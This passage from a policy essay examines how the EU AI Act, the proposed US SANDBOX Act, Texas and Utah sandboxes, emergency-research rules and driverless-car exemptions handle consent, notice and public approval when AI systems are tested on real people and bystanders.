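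Article 60 allows law enforcement tests without consent only if asking for consent would prevent the test. Neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the people concerned, and the operator must delete their personal data afterwards.

A police force might want to test software that looks for pickpockets in video from a railway station. It cannot ask every passenger for consent, and pickpockets would be unlikely to give it. If the software wrongly flags a man and officers search him, the test has had a negative effect on him. An arrest is also a negative effect, even if the software was right. Read literally, the condition requires the police to run the software without acting on its alerts, which amounts to another shadow test.

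This exception is stricter than the Common Rule's general waiver, which allows minimal risk. A concern like the FCA's about skewed results would not be enough to invoke it.

The weakness is enforcement, because the passengers do not know about the test and cannot look it up. The police register it in the closed part of the database. If officers stopped a man because of an alert, he would have no reason to connect the stop with the test. His protection depends on the honesty of the police and on inspections by the authority.

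As worded, the exception does not cover asylum decisions or border control unless the work also counts as law enforcement. An asylum seeker would therefore have to consent before an agency tested a high-risk system on her case. But that agency may decide whether she can stay in the country, so refusing is even harder for her than for the job applicant.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It did not change Article 61 but extended the consent rule to more kinds of test. Article 60 originally covered only the uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as hiring and policing. Article 60 now also covers high-risk AI in products under certain EU safety laws, including medical devices and toys. Any testing rules in those laws continue to apply.

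A new provision, Article 60a, covers products such as cars, aircraft, trains and machinery, which the EU regulates mainly through separate laws for each sector. Each member state may decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in these products outside a sandbox. A state that allows them must notify the Commission and adopt a framework that includes consent, the six-month limit, protection for vulnerable people and qualified oversight. The company and the authority must agree on the testing plan, so the rule that silence means approval does not apply here.

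The framework need not include two of the conditions in Article 60: that companies register tests in the EU database, and that the system's outputs can be reversed. Leaving out the second is understandable, because a lorry's failure to brake cannot be reversed, but it removes a safeguard from the tests in which a mistake is most likely to kill someone. Consent does not make up for this, since it protects people in the vehicle but probably not pedestrians. The framework must still ensure a high level of protection for health and safety, and each member state will have to work out what that means for pedestrians.

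### Tests inside a sandbox

The titles of Articles 60 and 61 refer to testing "outside AI regulatory sandboxes", which suggests that a company could avoid the consent rule by joining a sandbox. Article 57 requires every member state to have an AI sandbox, and the Omnibus moved the deadline from August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The company and the authority agree on a sandbox plan with appropriate safeguards, and the company will not face administrative fines if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Article 58 also requires them to agree on specific terms and safeguards for any real-world test, but neither article contains its own consent rule.

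The consent rule applies to real-world tests inside a sandbox through Article 76, which requires supervising authorities to check that these tests comply with Article 60. Authorities may relax the time limit and, surprisingly, the protection of vulnerable groups, but they may not waive consent. The Omnibus supports this reading because it requires the sandbox plan to incorporate the real-world testing plan where one applies.

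Sandboxes also admit systems that are not high-risk, which Article 60 does not cover. A company testing a companionship chatbot in a sandbox might need its users' consent to the test only if the authority required it in the plan.

The Commission published a draft of more detailed sandbox rules in December 2025, according to EPRS. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes requirements that each plan cover objectives, timelines, methods and safeguards, and that sandboxes admit only systems not yet on the market. The final version of the rules could settle what companies must tell the people on whom they test their systems.

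The recommendation on sandboxes that the member states agreed on 4 December 2026 leaves the AI Act in place. The Commission proposed it in September as a common framework for fields that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU law. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, welcomed the proposal as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

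The Brussels Times reported that the conditions for companies taking part could cover eligibility, liability, intellectual property, confidential information and a plan for bringing the product to market. The reported terms include procedures for stopping harmful experiments but offer little else to the people on whom companies test their products, and they don't include consent or notice.

### In force, but apparently unused

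The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone the separate chapter that contains the testing rules. Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives the same date for the new provisions on testing. A company that runs a real-world test under Article 60 today must therefore obtain consent.

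No company or authority appears to have announced such a test by early December 2026. The rules are only four months old, and a police test would not appear in the public database. Sandboxes have also been slow to open. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), citing the European Parliament's research service, reported that only Spain had an operating sandbox in August 2025, while sixteen member states had communicated no plans. The Spanish sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, but it opened before Article 60 applied, so it does not show how the consent rule works.

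The postponement has also given companies a reason to avoid formal tests. Until December 2027, the developer of the hiring tool can sell it to the supermarket chain without meeting the high-risk duties, and the AI Act does not require applicants' consent to a product that is already on the market. If the developer sells the tool before that date, the duties will generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. But if the developer runs a real-world test first, it needs an approved plan and the consent of every applicant it tests. Data protection and discrimination law apply whether or not the developer runs a test.

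This is perverse. Requiring consent for a test but not for a finished product will make sense once the high-risk duties apply, because the finished product will have passed an assessment that the test version has not. For now, employers can use a finished hiring tool on applicants without either the assessment or the applicants' consent.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that the AI Act organises experiments with AI and so helps to determine "who bears technological uncertainty". It also points out that a company cannot escape the Act by calling its product a "beta", because even free supply can count as putting a system on the market. That will be an important protection once the high-risk duties apply to systems on the market. Until then, the label makes little difference, and job applicants bear much of the uncertainty without anyone having to ask for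 their consent.

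## The case for notice and a free choice

Many supporters of exempted trials agree that users should know what they are using, but see no need to treat them as research subjects. They think the operator should state the important facts briefly and let each adult decide whether to use the service. Users would not have to sign anything, and no ethics board would have to approve the trial first.

Utah's AI office holds roughly this view. "The state doesn't take a position on whether people should like this business," its director, Zach Boyd, said of the Doctronic pilot. Matthew Allen, a medical student who works on AI at UC San Diego Health, quoted Boyd with approval in a Salt Lake Tribune opinion article, *Utah’s willingness to test AI in health care, rather than fear it*. Allen thinks the state should ensure safety and transparency, then leave patients free to opt in or out according to their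 own values.

### Why a notice might be enough

Adults already take comparable risks as consumers. They can buy ibuprofen, for example, without signing a research consent form. Allen cites Bob Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who points out that regulators have moved drugs such as ibuprofen from prescription to over-the-counter sale, and that patients get treatments for obesity or hair loss online from doctors they have never met. He doubts that bypassing the doctor entirely would be any riskier.

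But Wachter said the AI tool must first go through "rigorous assessment and certification". Ibuprofen was a prescription drug for years before American regulators let people buy it over the counter. An exempted trial usually comes before that kind of assessment and is meant to supply the evidence for it. Ibuprofen packets also carry warnings about who should not take the drug and when to stop. If an AI system is like an over-the-counter drug, its users should get at least that much information about the risks.

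Supporters also worry that long forms put people off. Renewing a prescription should take a few minutes, and a patient who must first read nine explanations and sign a form might give up and go without the medicine. Allen describes patients' failure to take their medication as a major cause of worsening disease and of billions of dollars in avoidable costs. Someone who declines to join a drug trial can usually continue ordinary treatment, but a patient who abandons a refill may have no medicine until the next appointment. The harm a consent procedure can cause is a good reason to keep the explanation short, but not to leave out the most important facts.

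The third argument is about the role of the state. Some people would give up a conversation with a doctor for a quick answer at midnight, and others would not want to. Officials have no special insight into which of them is right. A state that only requires honesty lets both groups have what they want and respects their ability to decide for themselves, which is also the first principle of the Belmont Report.

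Users may not notice, however, that neutrality about whether people should like a service is different from neutrality about whether it is safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that admission to its programme is not an endorsement or approval, and describes an agreement as a decision that a particular use is "worth studying under supervision". A patient who hears that the state has allowed an AI system to renew prescriptions could reasonably conclude that the state has found it safe. To remain neutral, officials need to make sure that patients learn what the permission means before they rely on it.

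### Five things a notice can reveal

Whether a notice supports a free choice depends on what it contains. Imagine that a state lets a company offer an AI legal adviser to tenants who face eviction, although state law normally reserves legal advice for licensed lawyers. A tenant opens the app after receiving an eviction notice. The company could tell her up to five things:

1. **That this is an AI.** "You are talking to software, not to a lawyer."
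2. **That it is on trial.** "We are testing this service until June to find out whether its advice is reliable."
3. **That a named protection is suspended.** "Only licensed lawyers may normally give legal advice. The state is not enforcing that rule against us during the test."
4. **What the risks are.** "The software sometimes gets court deadlines wrong. If you miss one, you could lose your home."
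5. **What the alternative is.** "The county legal aid office gives free advice. The wait is about three weeks."

The first level of notice is useful to people who dislike dealing with machines, but it contains no information about the trial. A thoroughly tested product would carry the same notice. The tenant learns from the second level that nobody yet knows how reliable the service is.

The third matters because people fill gaps in their knowledge with assumptions. Most tenants would expect anyone who gives legal advice to have a licence that can be taken away. A tenant who learns that this protection is missing might ask a lawyer to check the software's answer. The notice has to name the protection to have this effect, because "we take part in a regulatory sandbox" means very little to someone who has never heard of one.

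The last two levels let her compare her options. She needs the fourth to judge how serious a mistake would be, and the fifth to know what she would be giving up by using the app and where to go if she would rather not use it.

People who favour a free choice have good reason to want all five, since people can't weigh a risk or an alternative they haven't been told about. The five sample notices above total fewer than 100 words and would fit on a phone screen. They would still fall well short of research consent, because the tenant would not sign anything and no independent board would have reviewed the trial. So the worry about long forms doesn't justify stopping at the first level.

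### The SANDBOX Act's website notice

The most ambitious American proposal for exempted AI trials, Senator Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), relies on notice. It would allow waivers even of regulations that Congress expressly ordered agencies to write, which raises the question of whether companies could also avoid the rules on research consent.

An applicant must be subject to US jurisdiction and must have a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. It must disclose any criminal convictions of its senior managers, name the rules it wants lifted and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks. Under the bill, those benefits can be to consumers, jobs, the progress of AI or the efficiency of the applicant's own business.

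The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme and could also propose waivers for other companies to use. Kraus (2026) points out in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that if the agency concerned refused, the director could appeal and then decide the appeal.

A waiver could reach its ten-year limit with little scrutiny, because the director would have to grant each two-year renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the breach. The company would not need to show that its product had worked well.

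In return, the company must publish eight items of information "through a publicly accessible website or similar public means" before it offers an AI product to consumers. These include the company's name, a description of its part in the programme, its remaining legal liability and where to complain. Where applicable, it must also state that the product is being tested, "may not function as intended" and may expose consumers to certain risks.

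This goes well beyond telling people that they are dealing with an AI, but the bill doesn't require the company to show anyone the notice when they use the system. The tenant facing eviction would see it only if she looked for it or if the company chose to put it in the app.

The required content of the notice also has gaps. The company must describe its participation, but the bill does not expressly require it to name the rule that has been lifted, and the company does not have to mention an alternative. It must call the product a "temporary demonstration" that may end after the first period, which would poorly describe a service in its ninth year.

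The warning about risks has a more serious flaw. It covers the risks that the agency identified in its written decision. If an overworked agency missed its deadline and the director let the application through by default, there would be no agency record of risks to include in the notice, and the rules could be waived without consumers being told of any specific risks.

Even a diligent agency might record too little. The bill requires it to look for risks to health and safety, unfair or deceptive practices, and economic damage, which it defines as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets. That definition covers a flooded basement but might not cover a lease lost because of bad legal advice, although the agency could choose to list such a loss anyway.

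Some people would get no notice. The notice duty applies to AI products and services offered to consumers, but companies could also obtain waivers for "development methods", which include business models that use AI. A bank that used AI internally to assess loan applications might argue that it was using a development method and so owed applicants no notice.

The example matters because, according to Kraus, the US Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing the requirement that lenders explain credit refusals. The bill could not remove that requirement entirely, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles applicants to reasons. But it could lift regulators' more detailed rules about what a lender must explain. The suspended protection would then itself be a kind of notice, which a general statement on a website would not replace.

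### What the bill leaves in place, and where it stands

Kraus notes that the bill could not waive federal statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue. It specifically protects claims for actual damages and equitable remedies, such as a court order to stop a harmful practice. Companies could still face prosecution for offences that their waiver did not expressly cover, and would have to report harmful incidents to officials within 72 hours.

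Cruz bases his defence on these limits. "A regulatory sandbox is not a free pass," he said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). His announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, described the bill as simplifying regulation "while preserving accountability". He has also argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, and that AI tools can help patients, for example to recover from strokes.

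Opponents worry less about the wording of the notice than about how many rules could be waived in exchange for it. Public Citizen warned of "hall passes" for companies with untested tools. In December 2025, dozens of public interest groups signed the Center for Progressive Reform's *Joint Letter to Congress Opposing the SANDBOX Act (S. 2750)*, which objected that the bill would put companies' deregulatory aims above the public interest. The Center for American Progress also criticized the bill in a September 2026 report, *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*.

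The "Trojan horse" charge has some basis in the bill's text. Each year, the director would send Congress a list of regulations to repeal or amend, and Congress could adopt the changes through a fast procedure that needs only simple majorities. Kraus thinks updating old rules is reasonable, since many transport regulations assume a human driver, but he criticises the bill for not favouring amendment over repeal. He suggests that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

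The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and there is little sign that it will. *SANDBOX Act of 2025* (AIP, 2025), the American Institute of Physics's tracking page, lists no co-sponsors and no action since Cruz introduced the bill on 10 September 2025, even though he chairs the committee that would consider it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he has lately been negotiating a different bill, which would require developers of the most advanced models to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases. The SANDBOX Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

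### What Texas and Utah require

Texas has already enacted a sandbox with even weaker disclosure requirements. The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) lets a company test an AI system for up to 36 months "without obtaining a license, registration, or other regulatory authorization", and the state's Department of Information Resources can extend the test for good cause. An applicant must give officials an assessment of the effects on consumers, privacy and public safety and explain how it would deal with any harm. But nothing in the sandbox chapter requires the company to tell users that its system is on trial or that the state has waived a rule.

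Under the chapter, joining the sandbox does not release a company from certain duties in a neighbouring chapter, which includes a section headed "Disclosure to consumers" (Texas Legislature, 2025). That section covers only the first level, and only for some operators. Workforce Bulletin's *Lone Star State* explains that government agencies and health care providers must tell people in plain language that they are interacting with AI, even where this is obvious. A private company offering legal advice to tenants is neither, so these two chapters would apparently let it run its trial without notifying users.

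The company must nevertheless send the department "feedback from consumers" every quarter. That feedback would be more useful if the consumers knew they were testing something. A tenant who thinks the service is established may assume that she has misunderstood a strange answer. Knowing about the trial would give her a reason to report it.

Texas still has time to improve on this, because the department sets the application form by rule and must consult a new state AI council when it creates the programme. Appointments to the council were still pending when the department briefed its board in 2026, according to GovTech. By then the department had published a standard AI notice for the state's existing disclosure duties. It could write a similar notice for sandbox trials that covers all five levels.

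Utah leaves more to negotiation. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's general law requires businesses to disclose when people are dealing with AI in regulated occupations, and a 2025 act extended the duty to consumer transactions that use generative AI. Each sandbox agreement must also specify "the disclosures owed to consumers". Officials can therefore require a detailed warning for a dangerous product and a short one for a harmless product, but they can also accept a notice as limited as Doctronic's.

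The table sets these programmes beside the optional wording that Medicare offers to providers whose patients use devices in the FDA's TEMPO pilot.

| Must the notice reveal... | SANDBOX Act (bill) | Texas sandbox | Utah AI programme | Medicare's TEMPO wording (optional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that this is an AI? | Implied by the other items | Only for government agencies and health care providers | Yes, under general law | No |
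| that it is on trial? | Yes, if applicable | No | If the agreement requires it | Yes |
| that a named protection is suspended? | In general terms | No | If the agreement requires it | In part: the FDA has not evaluated effectiveness |
| what the risks are? | Those the agency recorded | No | If the agreement requires it | No |
| what the alternative is? | No | No | If the agreement requires it | No |

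The argument for a free choice depends on users having an alternative, but no programme in the table guarantees that they will learn about one. South Korea's rule, which makes operators disclose the exemption and how long it lasts, is better than most on the second and third levels.

### When the alternative is slow, expensive or absent

Even a clear notice doesn't give people another way to get help. If the tenant's hearing is on Friday and legal aid can't see her for three weeks, she has as little choice as the woman who needed benefits advice before her rent was due. A tenant with money can pay a lawyer and avoid the trial. If most users resemble the first tenant, the trial puts its risks mainly on people who are short of money, and it is hard to call their participation a free choice.

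Supporters have a strong reply. Banning the trial would leave the tenant with no advice at all, since she would still have no lawyer. Allen makes the same point about medicine. He writes that sceptics seem to imagine that a patient denied an AI prescription refill will instead have a thorough conversation with a well-rested doctor, when many patients face long waits and hurried visits. Kraus argues more generally that "real people bear real costs" when regulation slows innovation.

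This reply justifies offering the service only if the service is better than nothing, and the trial is supposed to test that. Bad advice can be worse than none. A tenant without any advice would probably turn up on Friday and ask the judge for more time. If the software wrongly told her that she didn't need to attend, she could lose her home by default. Before it approaches desperate people, the operator should therefore have good evidence from testing that its system rarely makes such mistakes.

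The reply is also no reason to tell the tenant less. A tenant with few options still has decisions to make, such as whether to check a deadline with the court clerk, and a warning about deadlines would help her more than it would help one who has a lawyer.

The state can also improve the alternative, not just describe it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says patients in its clinical pilots can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, and can request a free telehealth consultation with a licensed physician at any hour. A patient who chooses the software under those conditions probably prefers it. Neither the SANDBOX Act nor the Texas sandbox chapter requires anything similar. Small companies might object to the cost of providing human help, but a company that saves money by not having to meet a licensing rule can reasonably spend some of it on people who would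 rather not use its product.

The alternative also has to last as long as the trial. A county that sees thousands of tenants using a free app may be tempted to cut its legal aid budget, which would leave later tenants with less choice. A federal waiver could run for ten years, long enough for that to happen.

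## The case for public approval where individuals cannot be asked

The arguments for consent and for notice both depend on people dealing with the operator before a trial affects them. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb in front of a driverless car hasn't downloaded the app that carries the notice, and the operator can't know she will be there, let alone explain the trial and wait for her answer. Someone who phones a friend is in a similar position if the friend's phone checks callers' voices for signs of fraud. Supporters of public approval therefore conclude that a legitimate public body should decide, on behalf of everyone exposed, whether the risk is acceptable, and should attach conditions to its approval.

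Public approval does not excuse an operator from asking the people it can ask. A driverless taxi company can still seek its passengers' consent before they get in, whatever officials have decided about pedestrians.

### Why bystanders cannot each have a veto

American research rules protect a study's participants much better than the outsiders it might affect. The rules set no specific limit on the risk to outsiders and do not require their consent, the bioethicist Steel writes in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* (2026). He cites Holly Fernandez Lynch, who pointed out that this difference is hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of the two groups.

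Giving every bystander the same right to refuse would not work, as Steel explains. A driver imposes a tiny risk of death on every pedestrian she passes. If she stays at home instead, she very slightly increases the chance that her floor will collapse onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrians and the neighbour each had a veto, she could neither drive nor stay at home. Nearly every clinical trial also affects outsiders, if only by making it harder to park near the hospital, so requiring everyone's consent would end medical research. But Steel thinks the community as a whole can decide how people may drive, even though no single pedestrian can forbid a car to pass.

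Another approach is to limit the risk. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect others. A panel that considered such trials for Zika proposed a standard of "near-zero risk" for bystanders who had not consented. According to the Hastings Center, the panel concluded that a Zika trial might be ethical in principle but was not justified at the time, because it might not speed up a vaccine enough to be worth the risk.

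Members of the panel then proposed a way to review such cases. In *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research*, Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues (2018) argued that existing oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders. According to UW Newsroom's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*, they wanted funding agencies to keep a national database of reviewers and to look out for proposals that posed a substantial risk to bystanders who cannot protect themselves, or that took a contentious risk for a social benefit that might easily not materialise. A small group drawn from the database would examine these proposals.

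A near-zero standard would not work on roads, because no car meets it. An infection that escapes from a trial is also an additional danger, whereas a driverless taxi may take the place of a human-driven one. The panel's question about whether the knowledge is worth the risk applies more directly to roads. The first company to test driverless taxis in a city may teach officials a great deal, but the fifth to run a similar test on the same streets will probably teach them less, so they should expect a better safety case from it.

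### Emergency research without consent

American medicine has had a form of public approval since 1996. Suppose ambulance crews want to test a drug for severe bleeding. The patients are unconscious, the crew must give the drug within minutes, and nobody can know in advance who will be injured. The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) created "a narrow exception" to the informed consent requirement for such studies.

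The eCFR's current *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* begins with strict medical conditions. An ethics board must find that the patients' lives are in danger, that available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that earlier studies support the prospect of direct benefit to the patients. A physician with no other part in the study must agree. The researchers must still try to reach each patient's legal representative while there is time for the treatment to work. If they can find only another relative, they must ask whether that person objects.

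The rule also creates duties to the community. Before the study, representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which patients will come must be consulted, and the public must be told about the plan, its risks and its expected benefits. An independent committee monitors the data during the study, and afterwards the results must be made public, along with the participants' demographic characteristics. Patients or their families must be told of the patient's inclusion as early as feasible and may end participation without penalty. If a board refuses to approve a study, the company must tell the FDA and any other board considering an equivalent study.

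Steel explains that the FDA expects researchers to consider what the community tells them in the consultation, but doesn't require them to do what the community asks.

A road trial could not qualify under this exception, because a pedestrian has no life-threatening condition and a passing robotaxi offers her no treatment, only the possibility of safer streets in future. But the rule shows how much officials can do to protect people they can't ask for consent. A company that can run a fleet of cars can afford most of these measures, including a public meeting, a published plan, an independent monitor and a report on who bore the risk.

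### Unconscious patients and unknown callers in South Korea

South Korea faced the emergency-room problem with AI in 2026. On 6 May, its science ministry granted the trauma-room exemption that Kwon describes, which lets the operator film first and seek consent afterwards, as long as it removes identifying details.

Consent given after filming can't authorise the filming itself, but it is worth having if the operator deletes the video when a patient refuses. Some trauma patients die, however, and others never recover enough to decide. If the operator deletes their recordings, the system will be trained mainly on survivors and may perform worst on the most badly injured. If it keeps them, it does so without anyone's agreement. The American emergency rule at least requires researchers to inform the family of a patient who has died, if feasible. An exemption that relies on later consent needs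 to specify, before filming begins, what will happen to these patients' recordings.

The Korean exemption is easier to defend than a drug trial because it covers the collection of video rather than an untested treatment. The main danger is that somebody leaks or misuses the recordings, and better AI does not reduce it. Kwon therefore wants trials to test the safeguards as seriously as the technology. The safeguards include collecting as little as possible, controlling access, forbidding transfers to outsiders, limiting how long the operator keeps the data and setting criteria for stopping a trial.

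The voice-checking exemption followed on 30 July. The phone itself compares a caller's voice with the features of known fraudsters' voices, so the service need not send an innocent caller's voice to the company. A false match could still harm the caller, for instance if a patient ignored a hospital's call because the phone had marked it as fraud. A recorded message could warn every caller about the check. A fraudster who heard it would probably hang up, which would protect the phone's owner but spoil the test.

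### Trials that assign whole communities

In cluster randomised trials, health researchers assign whole villages, schools or hospitals at random to different treatments. Individuals often can't avoid these trials. Someone who lives in a town with an experimental anti-smoking campaign will see the advertisements whether or not she wants to. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives 15 recommendations for such studies.

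The statement gives little support to the idea that a mayor could consent for a city. It uses *gatekeeper* to mean a person or body that speaks for a group, such as a school principal. A gatekeeper may permit researchers to enrol the group if the position carries that authority and the members recognise it, but may not consent on behalf of individual members. Someone who decides for another person should know that person's values well, and normally decides for them only because they cannot do so themselves. A mayor does not know the values of a city's adult residents that well, and those residents can decide for themselves.

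The researchers must therefore obtain consent from each participant unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee can waive consent only if the study would not be feasible otherwise and the risk is minimal. A driverless car trial easily meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how well the car drives, because minimal risk includes the risks of daily life, and crossing a road full of human drivers is one of them. A trial of a car that drives at least as safely as people do would arguably qualify, but a company often runs the trial to find out whether its car is that safe.

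The pedestrian may also not count as a participant. She is not the intended recipient of the service, and the company is not deliberately changing her surroundings to study her. She might qualify if researchers obtained identifiable private information about her, but it is doubtful whether a camera on a public street captures such information. The statement's consent rules might therefore not apply to her. The statement does recommend consulting the community when a trial may substantially affect its interests, but researchers may decline to follow the advice.

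Finding the right gatekeeper can also be hard. In *Researchers’ perceptions of ethical challenges in cluster randomized trials*, experienced researchers said they had difficulty identifying who could legitimately enrol a municipality. Weijer and colleagues add that one gatekeeper may have authority over several others and may be unable to consider everyone's interests. The disputes between American states and their cities over driverless cars fit this description.

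*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* criticises the statement for asking researchers to justify programmes that somebody else chose to introduce. That complaint is fair when a university team is only measuring the effects of a new policy, but it doesn't apply to an operator that has sought an exemption to test its own product.

### When a government may experiment on its residents

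MacKay and Chakrabarti make the most developed argument for trials without consent in *Government Policy Experiments and Informed Consent*. They begin with Ontario, which obtained consent from the people in its basic income pilot but would not have needed anyone's individual consent to introduce a basic income by law. It seems odd that a small trial should require more permission than a law that applies to everybody.

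MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that consent protects the part of life over which each person has the right to decide. Welfare policy falls outside that part because a legitimate government has the right to rule on it, and residents may vote and protest but have no personal veto. A government may therefore experiment without consent if the institution that authorises the experiment has the right to rule on the policy in question and the data collection does not infringe people's autonomy. Because officials make mistakes and public trust is valuable, MacKay and Chakrabarti would have actual regulations also require that consent be impracticable to obtain. They also accept a minor infringement of rights if consent is impracticable and the expected social value is large enough.

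MacKay and Chakrabarti test their account on three real experiments. In 1985 the Tennessee legislature authorised a study of class sizes, in which 79 schools assigned pupils and teachers at random to smaller or regular classes. Most parents and teachers did not individually consent. MacKay and Chakrabarti think their consent wasn't needed, because the state decides class sizes anyway and the researchers collected much the same data that schools normally collect.

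The second experiment was a pilot that the US Department of Agriculture began in Massachusetts in 2011. It gave 7,500 randomly chosen households an extra 30 cents for every dollar of food benefits they spent on certain fruit and vegetables. Asking for consent would have left out people who were less willing to join. It would also have changed the policy being tested, since the government would not ask for consent if it introduced the incentive for everyone. This experiment passes too. But although the households received several notices, only 62 per cent said four to six months later that they had heard of the pilot. Officials who plan to inform a whole city about a trial through public announcements should expect to miss many people.

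The last case is harder. In 1997 researchers in Pakistan sprayed a new insecticide inside homes across 180 square kilometres to see whether it reduced malaria. Village elders agreed, but the researchers did not ask individuals. MacKay and Chakrabarti doubt that a government has the authority to spray inside someone's home without consent, and they don't treat the elders' agreement as settling the matter.

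On this account, driverless cars are easier to justify than indoor spraying, because governments already decide who may drive on public roads. The case for checking callers' voices is less clear. People can reasonably expect some control over their private conversations, so a system that sent recordings to a company might fail the condition on data collection even if one that worked entirely on the phone passed.

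MacKay and Chakrabarti also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a public body that could not enact a policy probably can't authorise an experiment with it either, unless the body with that power has agreed. An agency that wants to suspend an act of the legislature therefore needs the legislature's permission, which Utah's AI office has by statute.

The argument is weaker when the experiment mainly serves a company. MacKay and Chakrabarti argue that governments may experiment because they need knowledge to govern justly and promote residents' wellbeing. A trial that shows whether driverless taxis reduce injuries would provide such knowledge, but one that shows how much passengers will pay for them would mainly benefit the operator. It is hard to see why pedestrians should bear a risk for that. An approval should therefore state what the public expects to learn.

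### Exemptions from vehicle safety standards

Exempted trials that affect bystanders have been run longest on roads. Federal safety standards in the United States cover equipment such as brakes, windows and mirrors, and many are written for vehicles with human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can let a manufacturer sell a limited number of vehicles that do not comply, which it says is "primarily to test new technologies". According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, these exemptions cover production over two or three years.

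*49 USC 30113* lets a manufacturer apply for an exemption on the ground that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Such an exemption may cover no more than 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12 months. The government kept this cap when it announced a faster process in NHTSA's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process*.

The cap limits how many bystanders are put at risk if officials have misjudged how safe a vehicle is. But it applies nationally, so unless the exemption adds local limits, a company could put all 2,500 vehicles in one city, whose residents would then bear nearly all the risk.

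Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, went through this process with a vehicle that has no steering wheel. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) published the company's application and invited comments until 10 April on whether to grant it and what conditions to attach. The agency approved it on 29 July, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026). NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* exempts the vehicle from parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, rear visibility and the protection of occupants in a crash.

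NHTSA says it will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which may expand as the driving system matures. This is sensible because officials can start with limited exposure and increase it as evidence accumulates. NHTSA has set tighter limits on pure demonstrations. In one permission letter, it restricted the company to a list of named vehicles and barred it from earning revenue from rides.

The legal test is less reassuring for pedestrians because it compares *overall* safety, so a vehicle that protected its passengers much better and pedestrians slightly worse might pass. A pedestrian who objected to that trade-off could send NHTSA a comment, but so could anyone else in the country, and the agency was free to reject it. The process gave no special role to residents of the cities where Zoox would operate.

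A manufacturer can also avoid the comment period by deciding that it needs no exemption, because American car companies certify their own compliance with the standards. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Tesla did this for up to 1,000 Cybercabs and that NHTSA was investigating by September.

### Tempe and San Francisco

Federal standards cover the vehicle, but states largely decide who or what may drive it. In the two best-known cases of injury to pedestrians, companies were testing or using driving software on adapted production cars with a state's permission. Neither case depended on a federal exemption, but both show what can happen when public officials accept a risk on behalf of bystanders.

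One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at her phone.

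Arizona's governor had welcomed Uber's cars and promoted the state's light regulation, but he suspended the company's tests after the death. The board mainly blamed the safety driver's inattention, but it also criticised Uber's safety management and the state's insufficient oversight. It recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing the risks when they apply for permission to test, and that independent experts evaluate the applications. The residents of Tempe had no formal say in whether the tests should begin.

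San Francisco had more opportunity to object. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission held a long public hearing on whether Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides throughout the city at all hours. City officials opposed the expansion, and the fire chief complained that the cars were obstructing emergency crews. The commission approved the expansion three to one, and the city could not overrule the decision.

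On 2 October a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, finding that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Nobody at the hearing had raised this exact sequence of events, and it would be unfair to call that a failure of the hearing. The hearing gave local officials a chance to report problems that a state regulator might not have seen for itself, but it gave them no power to require a slower expansion.

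### Waymo's safety record and the freeway bar

The evidence for driverless cars is much better now than it was in 2018. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had compared more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with the record of comparable human drivers, and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. With the same reduction, a district that has 50 injury crashes a year would have nine.

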